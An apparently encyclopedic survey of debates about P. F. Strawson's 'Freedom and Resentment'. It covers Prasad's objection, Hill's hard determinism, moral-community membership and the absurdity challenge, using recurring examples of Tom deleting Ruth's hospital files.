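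Strawson could make the argument valid by adding that reactive attitudes are inappropriate only if one of the recognised pleas applies. But he would then be assuming what he set out to prove, that determinism is not a further plea. Prasad does not deny that determinism leaves the recognised pleas as they are. Fischer raises a different objection by asking whether determinism might make one of them, "He couldn't help it", apply to everybody.

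In a two-page reply, Strawson conceded that Prasad "shows conclusively" that the argument is either invalid or question-begging. De Mesel knows of no other place where Strawson repudiated an argument or claim from the lecture.

Strawson withdrew only the inference from "determinism does not bring any of the usual pleas with it" to "determinism is irrelevant to responsibility". The premise still stands, as do his claims about why people take the objective attitude and how deeply they are committed to ordinary relationships, and his claim that the framework needs no outside justification. He also kept the conclusion, and in a 1998 reply to Simon Blackburn he still called the whole issue between determinists and libertarians "an irrelevance".

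But Strawson now defended this conclusion directly. He listed what acting freely involves and said he found nothing in the list that conflicts with every event having a cause. He was content if this made him a "mere compatibilist". De Mesel thinks the change is small, since Strawson gave up only the idea that he need not explain how freedom and determinism are compatible. The loss is more serious for readers who hoped the reversal would spare them that explanation. Strawson also agreed with Prasad that it is unclear what affirming or denying determinism amounts to until someone spells out the thesis in detail. This casts doubt on Strawson's earlier attempt to do without such detail.

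De Mesel finds a better argument in Strawson's emphasis on quality of will. On this view, ignorance and compulsion matter to responsibility because they affect whether someone has shown good will, ill will or indifference. Anyone who thinks determinism matters to responsibility must therefore show that it matters to quality of will. They would have to argue, for instance, that in a deterministic world there is no difference between treading on a hand by accident and doing it out of contempt. This argument explains why some considerations belong on the list of pleas and determinism does not, rather than simply assuming that the list is complete.

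A pessimist could deny that quality of will is all that matters. The exemptions give him some support, since a four-year-old can act spitefully without being fully answerable. He might say the same of Tom, who did not choose the causes of his envy any more than the child chose to be four. Strawson's best reply is that the child is exempt because he cannot yet understand the demand for regard, whereas Tom can. The pessimist must then explain why it should also matter that Tom did not choose those causes.

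Emilsson suspects that Strawson saw no need to argue this point because he thought people exempt one another for many different reasons, which share no general condition, such as free will, that determinism could undermine. Emilsson therefore regards Prasad's suggestion as merely a logical possibility until someone explains how determinism by itself could exempt people. This is a fair challenge to pessimists, though they may be able to meet it.

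### Hill's Strawsonian hard determinism

One way to meet the challenge is to compare determinism with manipulation. Suppose neuroscientists cause a man called Plum to decide to kill White. Plum does not seem responsible. Now suppose that Plum is an ordinary man, and that the past and the laws of nature cause him to make the same decision. If the two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally, he isn't responsible in the second case either, and no one is responsible for anything if determinism is true.

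Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, reply that it matters how many people are affected. The neuroscientists control only Plum, whereas determinism would apply to everyone. People can stop holding one man responsible and carry on as before, but if they stopped holding anyone responsible, they would lose the reactive attitudes and the relationships that depend on them.

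Hill (2024), in *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, accepts this reply to philosophers such as Derk Pereboom, who want people to revise their practices of praise and blame. But he thinks a hard determinist, someone who believes that determinism is true and rules out responsibility, need not ask for any revision. Hill attributes four claims to Strawson:

- It would be very bad to give up the reactive attitudes.
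- People are unable to give them up.
- To be responsible is to be an appropriate target of these attitudes.
- Only considerations internal to the practice can threaten someone's responsibility.

Hill argues that all four could be true even if nobody were responsible for anything. Coming to *believe* that nobody is responsible would destroy people's relationships, but those relationships wouldn't necessarily suffer if this were true and people didn't believe it. Ruth would go on resenting Tom and loving her sister. Neither would be an appropriate target of these attitudes, but she could at most come close to accepting that.

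One might object that, for Strawson, responsibility consists in the practice, and the practice obviously exists. Hill replies with an analogy. Suppose an act is wrong only if a loving god forbids it, and the only god is evil. Then nothing is wrong, whatever the evil god forbids. Similarly, people can blame each other without anyone being an appropriate target of blame. Strawson's followers could drop the word "appropriate", but that would return them to the cruder view that people are responsible just because others blame them.

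Coates (2018) gives a reason to doubt that hard determinism would leave so much unchanged. He argues that we cannot make sense of how promises bind, why consent matters, or what is wrong with paternalism if hard incompatibilism is true. This is the view that people lack the free will they would need to be responsible, whether or not determinism is true. If he is right, Tom's promise to restore Ruth's files might not bind him, even if both of them were sure that it did. Accepting the view would then mean giving up more than Hill suggests, though this would not show that the view is false.

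Hill and the token-pessimist are right that people's inability to live without the reactive attitudes does not show that these attitudes are ever appropriate.

But Hill also needs to claim that determinism removes responsibility by the practice's own standards. This isn't one of the four claims he attributes to Strawson, and Strawson rejects it. Hill supports it with Pereboom's view that people who found out that a single individual was determined would have reason to stop holding him responsible. The example of the neuroscientists doesn't establish this, because they do more than make Plum's decision inevitable. They use him to carry out their own plan, much as a hypnotist might use Tom. Ruth would excuse the hypnotised Tom without any view about determinism. In a fair comparison, the neuroscientists would have given Plum a spiteful character years ago and then left him alone with his understanding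 and self-control intact. It is much less clear that he would not be responsible for killing White in that case.

Hill's four claims also leave out quality of will, which is central to Strawson's account. If resentment is appropriate towards ill will in someone who can understand the demand for regard, it is appropriate towards Tom whether or not determinism is true. A hard determinist can reject that standard or add to it, but he would need an argument for doing so, and none follows from Strawson's other commitments.

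## Whether membership is enough for responsibility

Suppose Tom deleted Ruth's files out of envy, and determinism neither excuses nor exempts him. On one reading of Strawson, Tom's membership of the moral community is enough for him to be a responsible agent, as it is for every member. A critic may still think that he needs something more, such as a character he chose for himself.

Cuypers (2019), in *The Strawsonian and Ledger Conception of Moral Responsibility*, finds the claim that membership is enough for responsibility in Watson's 2014 essay and calls it a default-and-challenge position. On this view, people are responsible just by being members of the moral community, unless someone can challenge this with an excuse or an exemption, which happens only in exceptional circumstances.

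### The argument

Strawson doesn't set out an argument for the claim step by step, but one can build it from his remarks:

1. A responsible agent is someone on whom the moral demand lies.
2. The demand lies on every member of the moral community unless something suspends it.
3. Only an exemption suspends it.
4. An exempt agent is, to that extent, not a member.

It follows that every member is a responsible agent. If Tom is a member, he isn't exempt, because exempt agents aren't members. Only an exemption suspends the demand, so Tom is subject to it, and being a responsible agent is being subject to that demand. Where an exemption covers only part of someone's conduct, the conclusion applies to the rest. If Tom deletes certain folders compulsively, he may not be answerable for that, but he is still answerable for lying about it afterwards.

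Strawson comes close to stating the link between the demand, responsibility and membership in the sentence where he first mentions the moral community. His 1961 essay, which Cuypers quotes, also gives some support to the premise that the demand applies to every member. There Strawson describes a demand that society makes on someone "in virtue merely of his membership of the society in question", and adds that other demands depend on a person's position or relationships. A bus driver has to stop for passengers because he is the driver, but he must not shove them even when he is off duty.

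The premise that only exemptions suspend the demand needs to be stated more carefully, because people sometimes stop making the demand for other reasons. Suppose Ruth is so tired of quarrelling with Tom that she begins to treat him as something to work around, like a faulty printer. If making the demand is being prone to resentment, as Strawson says, she no longer makes it of Tom. But her tiredness hasn't exempted him, so the demand must apply to him even when she doesn't make it.

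Cuypers's explanation is that people who hold others responsible do so on the authority of the whole community rather than their own. He borrows the idea from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who called the attitude of the whole community the attitude of "the generalized other". On this view, the demand on Tom is one a normal member would make in Ruth's place, and it doesn't lapse when she gives up.

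A pessimist who thinks determinism also suspends the demand will reject the same premise, and the sufficiency claim gives Strawson no new reply.

The last premise concerns only exempt agents. Offenders remain members of the moral community on Strawson's account. An offender may also see himself as a member if he accepts his punishment as "his due" and doesn't resent it as he would ordinarily resent an injury. If membership meant good standing, the argument would leave out wrongdoers, whose responsibility is most often in question.

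### What the two kinds of plea add

Readers may summarize Strawson's view by saying that any member of the moral community who is neither excused nor exempt is responsible. If the argument is right, "nor exempt" adds nothing, because someone who is exempt has to that extent stopped being a member or not yet become one. The phrase "a current library member who hasn't cancelled his membership" is redundant in the same way. The extra words are harmless, though, and they remind readers how membership can end.

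Whether someone is a responsible agent is a separate question from whether he has an excuse. Tom is a responsible agent even when he is asleep or has a perfect excuse for deleting the files. Whether he has an excuse matters only when there is an injury to explain. If Ruth's drive breaks down by itself overnight, Tom has no excuse for the loss, but he doesn't need one because he didn't cause it. If membership and the absence of an excuse were enough for blame, he would be to blame for every computer failure in the hospital. He is to blame for an injury only if he brought it about and showed ill will or indifference in doing so.

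Someone can also be responsible for an act that gives nobody reason to blame or thank him. De Mesel points out that a person can meet all the conditions for acting responsibly while his will is neutral, neither good nor bad nor indifferent. If Tom moves one of his own folders to another drive, he can answer for moving it, but the move shows nothing about his regard for anyone.

### Is the argument circular?

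If "member" and "responsible agent" are two names for one status, saying that every member is a responsible agent is as uninformative as saying that every bachelor is unmarried. Suppose a teacher isn't sure whether a thirteen-year-old is fully responsible for spreading a rumour. Telling him that full members of the moral community are fully responsible won't help him decide.

One way to avoid the worry about circularity is to define membership independently of responsibility. In the 1961 essay, Strawson speaks of membership of a society, and people can belong to a society simply by living in it with others. Saying that the demand lies on people because they belong would then be informative. But a baby and a man with severe delusions also belong to their society in this sense, and both are exempt. The last premise is therefore false, and the words "nor exempt" are no longer redundant. Membership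 in this wide sense isn't enough for responsibility, and using the narrow sense, in which it is enough, brings back the worry about circularity.

Cuypers tries to avoid the circle by proposing that someone is responsible for an action if, and only if, and because, a normal member of his community would hold him responsible for it, barring excuses and exemptions. Cuypers keeps the word "responsible" out of the explanation by taking "hold responsible" to mean making the demand on someone or having reactive attitudes towards him. But the proposal still includes exemptions, so anyone who wants to know whether the thirteen-year-old is exempt still has to answer the teacher's question.

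Strawson's views on method suggest a different reply, which is to accept that the account is circular but deny that this is a fault. In *Analysis and Metaphysics*, Strawson (1992) explains that the charge "Your analysis is circular" is fatal if analysis means taking a complex idea apart, because the dismantling hasn't begun if one of the pieces still contains that idea.

Strawson prefers to think of concepts as items in a network, where people understand each concept by grasping its connections with others. For example, it may be impossible to explain knowledge fully without mentioning sense perception, or perception without mentioning knowledge. Ruth knows that the folder is empty because she can see that it is, and seeing differs from daydreaming partly because people come to know things by seeing. Someone who traces such connections may return to where he started and still have learned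 something. However, Strawson adds that "Some circles are too small", and that people can go round one of them and wrongly think they have discovered something. He leaves it to judgement which circles are too small.

An account that says only that members are responsible agents and responsible agents are members is circular and plainly explains too little. It can explain more by adding steps to the circle. Members are people of whom others demand regard, and those who make this demand are prone to resent anyone who seems to flout it. "He was pushed" shows that someone did not flout the demand, while "He's only four" shows that it doesn't yet fully apply to him. Responsible agents are the people to whom it does apply.

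Someone who has followed these connections can apply them to pleas that Strawson never mentions, which suggests that the circle is wide enough to be useful. For example, if Tom deleted the wrong folder because he misread Ruth's handwriting, he has an excuse, since the misreading bears on his regard for her and doesn't change his standing. Strawson also seems to have a network in mind near the end of the lecture, where he lists the concepts that concern him. He groups responsibility and guilt with membership of a moral community, and groups demand, indignation and condemnation with punishment. He connects the two groups but doesn't define any of these concepts by another.

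This reply rules out a reversal on which membership comes first and responsibility is built from it. In a network, one can explain membership by responsibility as well as responsibility by membership. Tom's membership is therefore not a separate fact that makes him responsible, in the way that paying a fee might make him a member of a tennis club.

The demand and the pleas may well be prior to the concept of responsibility in a weaker sense. Strawson allows that one concept is prior to another if people must be able to use the first before they can use the second, but not the reverse. In his example, the technical concepts of economics presuppose ordinary ones. Similarly, children protest "You promised!" and plead "I didn't mean to" years before they can talk about responsible agents, and it is hard to see how anyone could acquire the idea of a responsible agent without some experience of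 such exchanges. But the idea of membership of the moral community is at least as abstract as the concept of responsibility, so this argument gives it no priority.

Strawson's followers must also concede that we cannot use the sufficiency claim to decide a doubtful case. Two teachers who disagree about whether the thirteen-year-old is fully responsible will probably disagree about whether she is a full member, and for the same reasons. To make progress, they have to ask what she can understand and how well she can control herself.

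### Whether capacities do the real work

If teachers have to look at a girl's capacities to tell whether she is a member, perhaps her capacities make her responsible and her membership adds nothing. Even the default position, as Cuypers states it, requires a member to have the capacity for reciprocal relationships. Cuypers also points out that it is natural to explain excuses and exemptions by what an agent knew or could control. If a follower of Strawson says that resentment is appropriate when no plea applies, and explains the pleas in this way, he is committed to saying that resentment is appropriate when the agent had knowledge and control. Defenders of the "ledger" view give the same conditions for an act to count on someone's moral record.

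The conditions Strawson listed in his 1995 reply to Prasad seem to support this objection. De Mesel divides them into three negative and three positive conditions. The table gives them in that order, with ways Tom could fail each one and the kind of plea that results on Strawson's original classification.

| Condition | How Tom could fail it | Kind of plea |
|---|---|---|
| No overwhelming compulsion, external or internal | Someone pushes him against the keyboard | Excuse |
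| | He deletes folders compulsively | Exemption |
| The material and mental resources to do otherwise | He has no spare drive on which to save the files | Excuse |
| | A delusion leaves him unable to grasp what the files are | Exemption |
| The opportunity to do otherwise | A virus is spreading too fast for him to copy the files | Excuse |
| Knowledge of what he is doing | The computer department has told him the folder is a duplicate | Excuse |
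| Awareness of other possibilities | He has no idea that he could stop the virus without wiping the drive | Excuse |
| A choice made in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences | A hypnotist has planted the instruction | Exemption for the occasion |

De Mesel suggests that exemptions correspond roughly to failures of the negative conditions, and excuses to failures of the positive ones. As the table shows, the match is very rough. Someone who was pushed has an excuse, although the condition he fails, freedom from compulsion, is a negative one. A man who thinks the files contain orders to poison the staff fails a positive condition, because in one sense he doesn't know what he is doing, but his delusion exempts him.

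None of the six conditions mentions a community, a demand or resentment, but that need not mean Strawson came to do without them. The list concerns what it takes to act responsibly on a particular occasion, and it would be a poor guide to who is a responsible agent. For example, suppose a four-year-old pulls his sister's hair to get her toy. Nobody is forcing him, he is able to let go, and nothing prevents him. He knows he is pulling her hair and that he could stop, and he carries on because he wants the toy. He seems to meet every condition unless the "mental resources" include an understanding of why his sister's distress counts against what he is doing.

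Strawson may well have meant to include that understanding, but he doesn't say so, and anyone explaining why the boy is less answerable than an adult must add it. Watson requires the same understanding of anyone to whom others can address the moral demand. Membership does depend on capacities, as the objection says, but the idea of membership helps to pick out which capacities matter, which the list alone does not.

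Strawson stated some of the conditions differently in a 1998 reply to the philosopher David Pears, which De Mesel also discusses. In this version, an agent needs to be aware only of "what at least seemed to him other possibilities". The circumstances that defeat responsibility are those that prevent an act from showing good will, ill will or indifference.

These changes could affect the verdict on a particular case. Suppose a clerk hears a colleague fall in the corridor and decides to stay at his desk because he can't be bothered to help. The door has locked itself without his knowing, so he couldn't have gone out anyway. On the 1995 list, he had no opportunity to do otherwise. On the 1998 version, he is responsible for his decision to stay, because leaving seemed possible to him and his decision still showed his indifference. The later verdict seems better, although he isn't to blame for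 failing to help, since he couldn't have.

The clerk's case also shows why the conditions and the reactive attitudes need not conflict. On De Mesel's reading, the conditions show how the concept of responsibility operates, and the attitudes help explain why people have it. De Mesel quotes a 1963 essay on method in which Strawson said that one might not fully understand a concept without an explanation of why people have it, and that giving this explanation is not a historical enquiry.

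The concept of poison works in a similar way. A chemist can list poisonous substances and their lethal doses without mentioning anyone's wish to stay alive. But without that wish, people would have had little reason to group arsenic with foxgloves, or to leave out a harmless dye that turns the tongue blue. Likewise, people's concern for how others regard them explains why it matters whether Tom knew what was in the folder but not whether he has good eyesight, since poor eyesight doesn't stop anyone from showing contempt.

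De Mesel's answer gives the reactive attitudes an important role, but it limits what the sufficiency claim can mean. The claim means that members need nothing beyond the capacities that membership already involves, not that they are responsible whatever their capacities. This still excludes some proposed requirements, such as that people must have chosen their own characters or that their choices must have no sufficient causes. In *Analysis and Metaphysics*, Strawson says that nobody has ever stated intelligibly what this extra freedom would consist in, and he doubts that anyone can.

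Such a requirement is most likely to return through the ability to do otherwise, since Strawson himself accepts that ability as a condition. *Strawson's Method in 'Freedom and Resentment'* names it as one of two main challenges for his followers. Heyndels suggests that they ask why we should think incompatibilists mean the same thing by the phrase as other people do. This puts the burden of proof on the critic, who could meet it by showing that ordinary speakers would stop saying Tom could have left the files alone if they thought earlier causes had settled what he would do.

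Cuypers gives an example that seems to separate capacities from membership. Bill and Ben each torture a kitten for fun, freely and knowing that it is wrong. Bill feels guilty afterwards. Ben's mind and actions are exactly like Bill's, except that Ben has no reactive attitudes, because the part of his brain that would normally support them doesn't work. Cuypers thinks that, intuitively, Ben is just as blameworthy as Bill.

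If that is right, and Ben's lack of a moral sense keeps him out of the moral community, someone can be responsible without being a member. This wouldn't refute the sufficiency claim, which says only that all members are responsible. But it would suggest that knowledge and control are enough for responsibility without membership. Strawson's followers can answer, as Cuypers notes, that Ben resembles psychopaths whom people would not blame. They can also follow Watson and count Ben as a member because he understands the demand he is flouting. That seems the better answer, since it doesn't require excusing him for torturing a kitten.

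### Presuming that someone is a member

If membership depends on capacities, one could describe a member as someone who lacks no capacity that responsibility requires. Defenders of the usual order say that a responsible agent has every capacity it requires. If "lacks" just means "does not have", the two descriptions are true of exactly the same people. (In everyday speech, "lacks" often suggests that something is missing which ought to be there. In that sense a roof slate lacks nothing, so a follower of Strawson had better not use the word that way.)

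But the descriptions suggest different starting points for someone who doesn't know all the facts. Suppose Ruth finds a letter from 1890 in which her great-great-grandfather coldly disowns his pregnant daughter. Nobody can now find out much about his state of mind. If Ruth had to establish that he had each required capacity before regarding him as a responsible agent, she would have to suspend judgement. If she may presume that he had them all, she can be indignant at once, though she should reconsider if she later finds a doctor's note saying that he suffered from delusions about his family.

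People ordinarily make this presumption about adults, and the person they resent, or his friends, must show that a plea holds. Strawson says that people feel towards one another as towards "other selves", and that they don't reason their way to this from their own case. The presumption fits his account well, but it doesn't prove it, since defenders of the usual order can make the same presumption.

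The presumption is sensible only where most cases are normal. Suppose a man at the hospital's reception desk knocks Ruth's coffee over her papers and laughs. She will be annoyed without needing to know anything about him. If the same thing happens in a recovery ward where nearly all the patients are confused after an anaesthetic, she will probably assume that he is confused too. If he turns out to be an electrician there to mend a lamp, she will be annoyed after all. At the reception desk she needs evidence to excuse or exempt the man, while in the ward she needs evidence that he is answerable.

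The ward doesn't change what makes someone a responsible agent. The electrician was answerable for his behaviour even while Ruth took him for a patient, and a confused patient would not become answerable by wandering down to the reception desk. What is normal in a place affects only what people there may presume about each other. This may be part of what Strawson gets right when he talks of abnormality, since people can treat exemptions as exceptions only where most people they meet are not exempt.

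The background has to include some knowledge of how different capacities show in behavior. Strawson describes children as "potentially and increasingly capable" of holding the full range of moral attitudes and being their objects. Parents and teachers presume different things of children at different ages, and they can do so because they have seen many children grow up. Someone who had never met a child wouldn't know whether to treat a six-year-old's cruel remark as malice or as innocence. He would have similar difficulty judging any unfamiliar kind of being, such as a machine that talked like an adult.

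An entirely reasonable presumption can also be false. If Ruth's ancestor was severely deluded when he wrote the letter, he was not fully a responsible agent at the time, even if the doctor's note burned long ago and everyone who reads the letter condemns him. Some of Strawson's followers seem committed to denying this. De Mesel and Heyndels write in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility* that these followers often claim that practices of holding people responsible determine the facts about who is responsible. The sufficiency claim, that members of the moral community are responsible agents, doesn't depend on that view, because people can be wrong about who the members are.

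## Whether a practice could make anyone responsible

Some of Strawson's followers say that practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. If so, a society could apparently make severely mentally ill people responsible just by blaming them. This seems absurd, an objection that De Mesel and Heyndels call the absurdity challenge.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza raised an early version of this challenge in 1993. As Shoemaker (2017) reports in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, they imagined a world where people did not hold women and minorities responsible, and another where people did hold those with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. They thought people in both worlds would be mistaken, and that Strawson's theory "risks blurring the difference" between being responsible and being held responsible. Laura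 Ekstrom and Dana Nelkin later made similar objections, and Patrick Todd developed the challenge at length in *Strawson, Moral Responsibility, and the "Order of Explanation"* (2016). Todd uses "mental illness" to mean whatever sort undermines responsibility, so the challenge doesn't assume that every psychiatric diagnosis exempts people.

Todd compares the problem to a standard objection to divine command theory, the view that acts are right because God commands them. If God commanded murder, would murder be right? Believers may answer that God would never command it, since it is wrong, but then its wrongness doesn't depend on his commands. Similarly, if Strawson's followers answer that no society would blame the severely mentally ill, since they aren't responsible, they have gone back to explaining blame by responsibility.

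Suppose Tom and Ruth work at a hospital on a remote island. Tom has severe psychosis, and he deletes Ruth's files because he is convinced they contain orders to poison the staff. Nothing she shows him can change his mind. The islanders know all this, and their doctors understand psychosis as well as any in the world. But the islanders resent Tom as much as they would resent a colleague who had deleted the files out of envy, and they call him responsible. They treat everyone with psychosis this way.

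A society that mistook psychosis for spite would be wrong about the facts, and a defender of nearly any theory of responsibility could say so. The islanders have no false beliefs about Tom's illness, so it is harder to say what they have got wrong.

### Todd's dilemma

Todd finds two readings of the reversal among Strawson's followers and thinks neither gives them what they want. Beglin sets out the dilemma.

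They may mean that people are responsible because it is *appropriate* to hold them responsible. The islanders can then be wrong about Tom, since their resentment may be inappropriate. But libertarians can accept this view of responsibility too, and add that it is appropriate to hold people responsible only if they have a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. So on this reading the reversal doesn't count against libertarians, though many of Strawson's followers want it to.

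Or they may mean that people are responsible because their community *does* hold them responsible, or is disposed to. Libertarians can't accept this, because it makes the causes of Tom's choice irrelevant. Nobody else should either, because it means the islanders can't be mistaken about Tom.

It doesn't help much to count only the reactions people have under standard conditions, such as when they are calm and well informed. Shoemaker doubts that anyone could say what the standard conditions for anger are. In any case, the islanders may be calm, and they are well informed about Tom.

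Todd thinks a successful version of the reversal would have to avoid this crude view without becoming Platonic. On a Platonic view, the standards of responsibility would have held even if there had never been any human beings. Todd says a middle way would be a "neat trick, if it could be done".

Beglin agrees with Todd that no plausible version of the reversal is strictly incompatible with libertarianism. Any plausible version must allow that people have to meet certain conditions to be responsible, whatever their community thinks. The reversal adds only that these conditions depend on the practice. It doesn't determine whether they include a libertarian kind of freedom, because that depends on what the practice is like.

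But Beglin thinks the reversal can still give some reason to doubt libertarianism. Beglin finds it hard to imagine any concern behind resentment or gratitude that would make determinism relevant, much as De Mesel asks how determinism could affect quality of will. This result is weaker than many of Strawson's followers hoped for, but they should expect no more, because a claim about where the concept of responsibility comes from can hardly settle by itself what the concept includes.

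### Beglin on the concerns behind a practice

Beglin takes a position between the two extremes by appealing to the basic concerns behind the practice, such as the concern for other people's quality of will. In Beglin's example of a restaurant kitchen, the cooks are doing badly if they keep the plates too far away, even if they are all happy with the arrangement. A practice of blame can fail by its own standard in the same way.

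This explains how a whole society can blame the wrong people. Suppose everyone in a village thinks three-year-olds understand the consequences of what they do, and resents the children accordingly. If the children can't understand those consequences, they may be unable to show the ill will that the villagers resent. If so, the villagers are wrong by a standard they already accept. On Beglin's account, their mistake is about the children, not about what responsibility is.

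The islanders haven't made this mistake, because they know what Tom's illness has done to him. But if they care about quality of will, Beglin can still criticise them for keeping a practice that they know fails by their own standard. Tom was trying to save the staff, and by that standard this shows no contempt for Ruth.

Perhaps the islanders blame Tom because they are afraid of people with psychosis, or want to deter others. Beglin discusses a practice of this kind, in which a teacher penalises students for every absence, whatever the reason, to stop them from skipping class and making up excuses. The students would resent the policy because it ignores why they were absent. Beglin expects such practices to be unstable and unusual, since people's basic concerns show up in their reactions to these practices. On the island, Tom's sister would probably be indignant that her neighbours treat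 his delusion as if it were malice.

If the islanders don't care about quality of will at all, they are very unlike us. As De Mesel and Heyndels read him, Beglin mainly answers the challenge by arguing that human beings could not knowingly and systematically hold the severely mentally ill responsible, because doing so would not express the concerns behind human practices. Beglin says that beings without our basic concerns would relate to each other in fundamentally different ways. He thinks it is misleading to say that such beings might appropriately hold the mentally ill responsible, since it isn't obvious that they would share our concepts or be subject to the same reasons.

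The case is harder for Beglin's account if Tom means harm. Suppose Tom believes that an impostor has replaced Ruth, and deletes the files because he hates the impostor. The islanders can say that they care about quality of will and that Tom's was bad. Beglin answers that people need certain rational and evaluative capacities before their actions can reflect ill will. This is plausible in Tom's case, because he hates someone who doesn't exist. But a concern for quality of will doesn't determine exactly which capacities are necessary, and two societies that share it might require different ones.

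### De Mesel and Heyndels on criteria

De Mesel and Heyndels ask what would happen if people began to treat chairs as tables and call them "tables". In one sense, chairs would still not be tables, since eating dinner off a chair doesn't turn it into one. But if nearly everyone did this for long enough, the word "table" would gain a new sense that covered both, and chairs would be "tables" in that sense, though not in ours.

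De Mesel and Heyndels distinguish two meanings of the claim that practices fix the facts about responsibility. According to the criterion thesis, our practices fix what counts for or against someone's being responsible, and the world determines whether a particular person meets these criteria. According to the obtainment thesis, holding someone responsible also makes it true that he meets them. They reject the obtainment thesis, which is the crude view from Todd's dilemma, because it rules out mistakes about who is responsible.

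On the criterion thesis, our practices only partly determine whether Tom is responsible. They make the loss of certain mental capacities count against responsibility, but whether Tom has lost them is a fact about him. The thesis doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible. Similarly, people's practices defined a witch as a woman with evil magic powers, but no woman ever had such powers. Todd has since written a paper on the possibility of such "global error" about responsibility.

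The reply to the absurdity challenge has five steps:

1. Our practices determine the criteria for moral responsibility.
2. One of our criteria is that a responsible agent has certain mental capacities, which severely mentally ill people lack.
3. If people knowingly and systematically held agents without these capacities responsible, having them could no longer be a criterion.
4. Criteria at least partly determine what a word means, so these people would have a different concept from ours.
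5. Severely mentally ill people would therefore be "responsible" in the new sense, but not in ours, and this is no obvious reason to worry.

The words "knowingly and systematically" are important. If Ruth resents Tom until she learns of his delusion and then stops, the criteria haven't changed. They change only if people know about such delusions and go on blaming those who have them, as the islanders do.

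De Mesel and Heyndels also explain why the comparison with divine command theory fails. God could perhaps make a particular person responsible by changing the facts about the world. The islanders can change what the word "responsible" means on their island, but they can't restore Tom's grip on reality by resenting him.

On this view, a visitor who says Tom isn't responsible and an islander who says he is may both be right, just as a Briton can truly say that quarterbacks don't play football and an American can truly say that they do.

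De Mesel and Heyndels agree with Todd that this kind of answer doesn't prove libertarians wrong. But it means libertarians can't dismiss everyday practice as irrelevant to what responsibility really is. They have to show that, by the practice's own standards, determinism counts against responsibility. David Wiggins tried to show this by arguing that the ability to do otherwise, as people ordinarily understand it, is incompatible with determinism.

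Jonathan Bennett suggested that the ordinary concept of accountability might have some room for the Christian and Kantian thought that moral action has its source outside the world of causes. Strawson replied in 1980 that he preferred to draw the concept from its use and leave out its "reflective accretions". De Mesel and Heyndels admit that Strawson said too little about this in his lecture. Compatibilists still have to show that this thought is only an accretion, and libertarians have to show that it belongs to the concept.

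### Shoemaker on what merits anger

Shoemaker holds that people are blameworthy because they merit anger. He prefers "anger" to "resentment" because many philosophers now think resentment includes a judgement that someone has done wrong. If it does, explaining blameworthiness by resentment would assume the usual order, in which people merit anger because they are blameworthy.

Shoemaker supports his view by comparing blame with humour. He lists things people find funny, including Laurel and Hardy's failure to move a piano upstairs, a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise, and Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal*. Some theorists say such things are funny because they are incongruous, but a painting by Dalí can be incongruous and merely baffle people. Others say they are funny because they break a norm harmlessly, but so does someone too tired to floss. Shoemaker concludes that funny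 things have in common only that they merit amusement. He doesn't mean that they amuse most people, since a comedian can fill a theatre and still not be funny.

Shoemaker thinks blameworthy behaviour is just as varied. On the usual account, people are to blame for something bad if they caused it knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control. But he thinks a workman who throws slates off a roof without looking is to blame for nearly hitting a passer-by, although it never occurred to him that someone might be below. A man who laughs whenever a husband in a film beats his wife seems blameworthy for being amused, although he didn't choose to be. Two drivers can be equally reckless in texting at the wheel, but many people will blame one more if a dog happens to run in front of her car and she kills it.

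Shoemaker also cites his studies with David Faraci on JoJo, the dictator's son whose upbringing kept him from learning that cruelty is wrong. On a scale from one to seven, people rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about five on average, compared with about six for a similar man without this upbringing. This suggests that people don't treat moral knowledge as strictly necessary for blame, though Shoemaker admits that they may have had in mind a kind of blame that doesn't involve anger.

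Defenders of the usual account can add further conditions, for example that the workman should have known. Shoemaker expects counterexamples to these too, and thinks it is simpler to say that all these people merit anger. In *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility* (2018), Heyndels and De Mesel suggest that knowledge and control might instead normally make someone blameworthy but allow exceptions. Strawson described a similar relation in perception. Someone who seems to see a cup in front of him normally does see one, even though people sometimes hallucinate. Shoemaker's examples therefore count against a strict definition of blameworthiness, but they don't show that only anger could connect the cases.

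Shoemaker can say that anger doesn't fit Tom, however many islanders feel it. He thinks a person's sense of anger, like a sense of humour, can be defective, perhaps because of a brutal childhood. The islanders' sense of anger may be defective for a similar reason.

The table compares what these views imply about Tom when he deletes the files to save the staff.

| View | Is Tom responsible? | What have the islanders got wrong? |
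|---|---|---|
| People are responsible if blame is appropriate | Only if it is appropriate to blame him | Nothing, unless something makes blaming him inappropriate |
| People are responsible if their community blames them (the obtainment thesis) | Yes | Nothing |
| Beglin | No | They go against the concern behind their own practice, if they share our concerns |
| De Mesel and Heyndels | No, except in the islanders' sense of the word | Nothing by their own criteria, which differ from ours |
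| Shoemaker | No | Their anger doesn't fit him |

### Can a different concept be a mistake?

Calling a chair a table does no harm, but if the islanders call Tom responsible, they may put him in prison. A visitor who protests that Tom isn't responsible presumably wants them to release him. If De Mesel and Heyndels are right, the islanders can agree that Tom isn't responsible in the visitor's sense of the word and still keep him in prison.

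De Mesel and Heyndels reply by distinguishing two questions about whether blame is appropriate. The first is whether it is appropriate to blame a particular person, which people can settle by the criteria of their practice. The second is whether those criteria as a whole are appropriate, and De Mesel and Heyndels follow Strawson in thinking it misguided to ask this. They use his comparison with grammar. A teacher can correct a pupil's sentence by the rules of English, but has no further rules for deciding whether English grammar as a whole is correct.

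They do allow that there is reason to worry about a world in which people hold the mentally ill responsible, just as there is about one in which people laugh at genocide. So the visitor can call it cruel to imprison a sick man for something he did to save lives. This answers part of the objection. But the punishment seems cruel partly because Tom doesn't deserve it, and the islanders may have their own concept of desert too.

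Another of their replies fits the case badly. They say that holding people responsible in the new sense would involve attitudes such as disappointment or sadness, but no resentment or indignation, but the islanders shout at Tom, demand an apology and want him to suffer. The visitor could object that resentment involves a belief that the other person has shown disregard, and the islanders know that Tom showed Ruth none. If they really resent him, their resentment conflicts with what they believe. Otherwise, they should be able to say what they feel and why it calls for prison.

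De Mesel and Heyndels also point out that concepts can differ by degrees. Our concept of responsibility has changed over time, and other cultures may have concepts that partly overlap with ours. De Mesel and Heyndels have to allow for this, because otherwise people who argued in the past for new exemptions would only have been talking about something other than responsibility.

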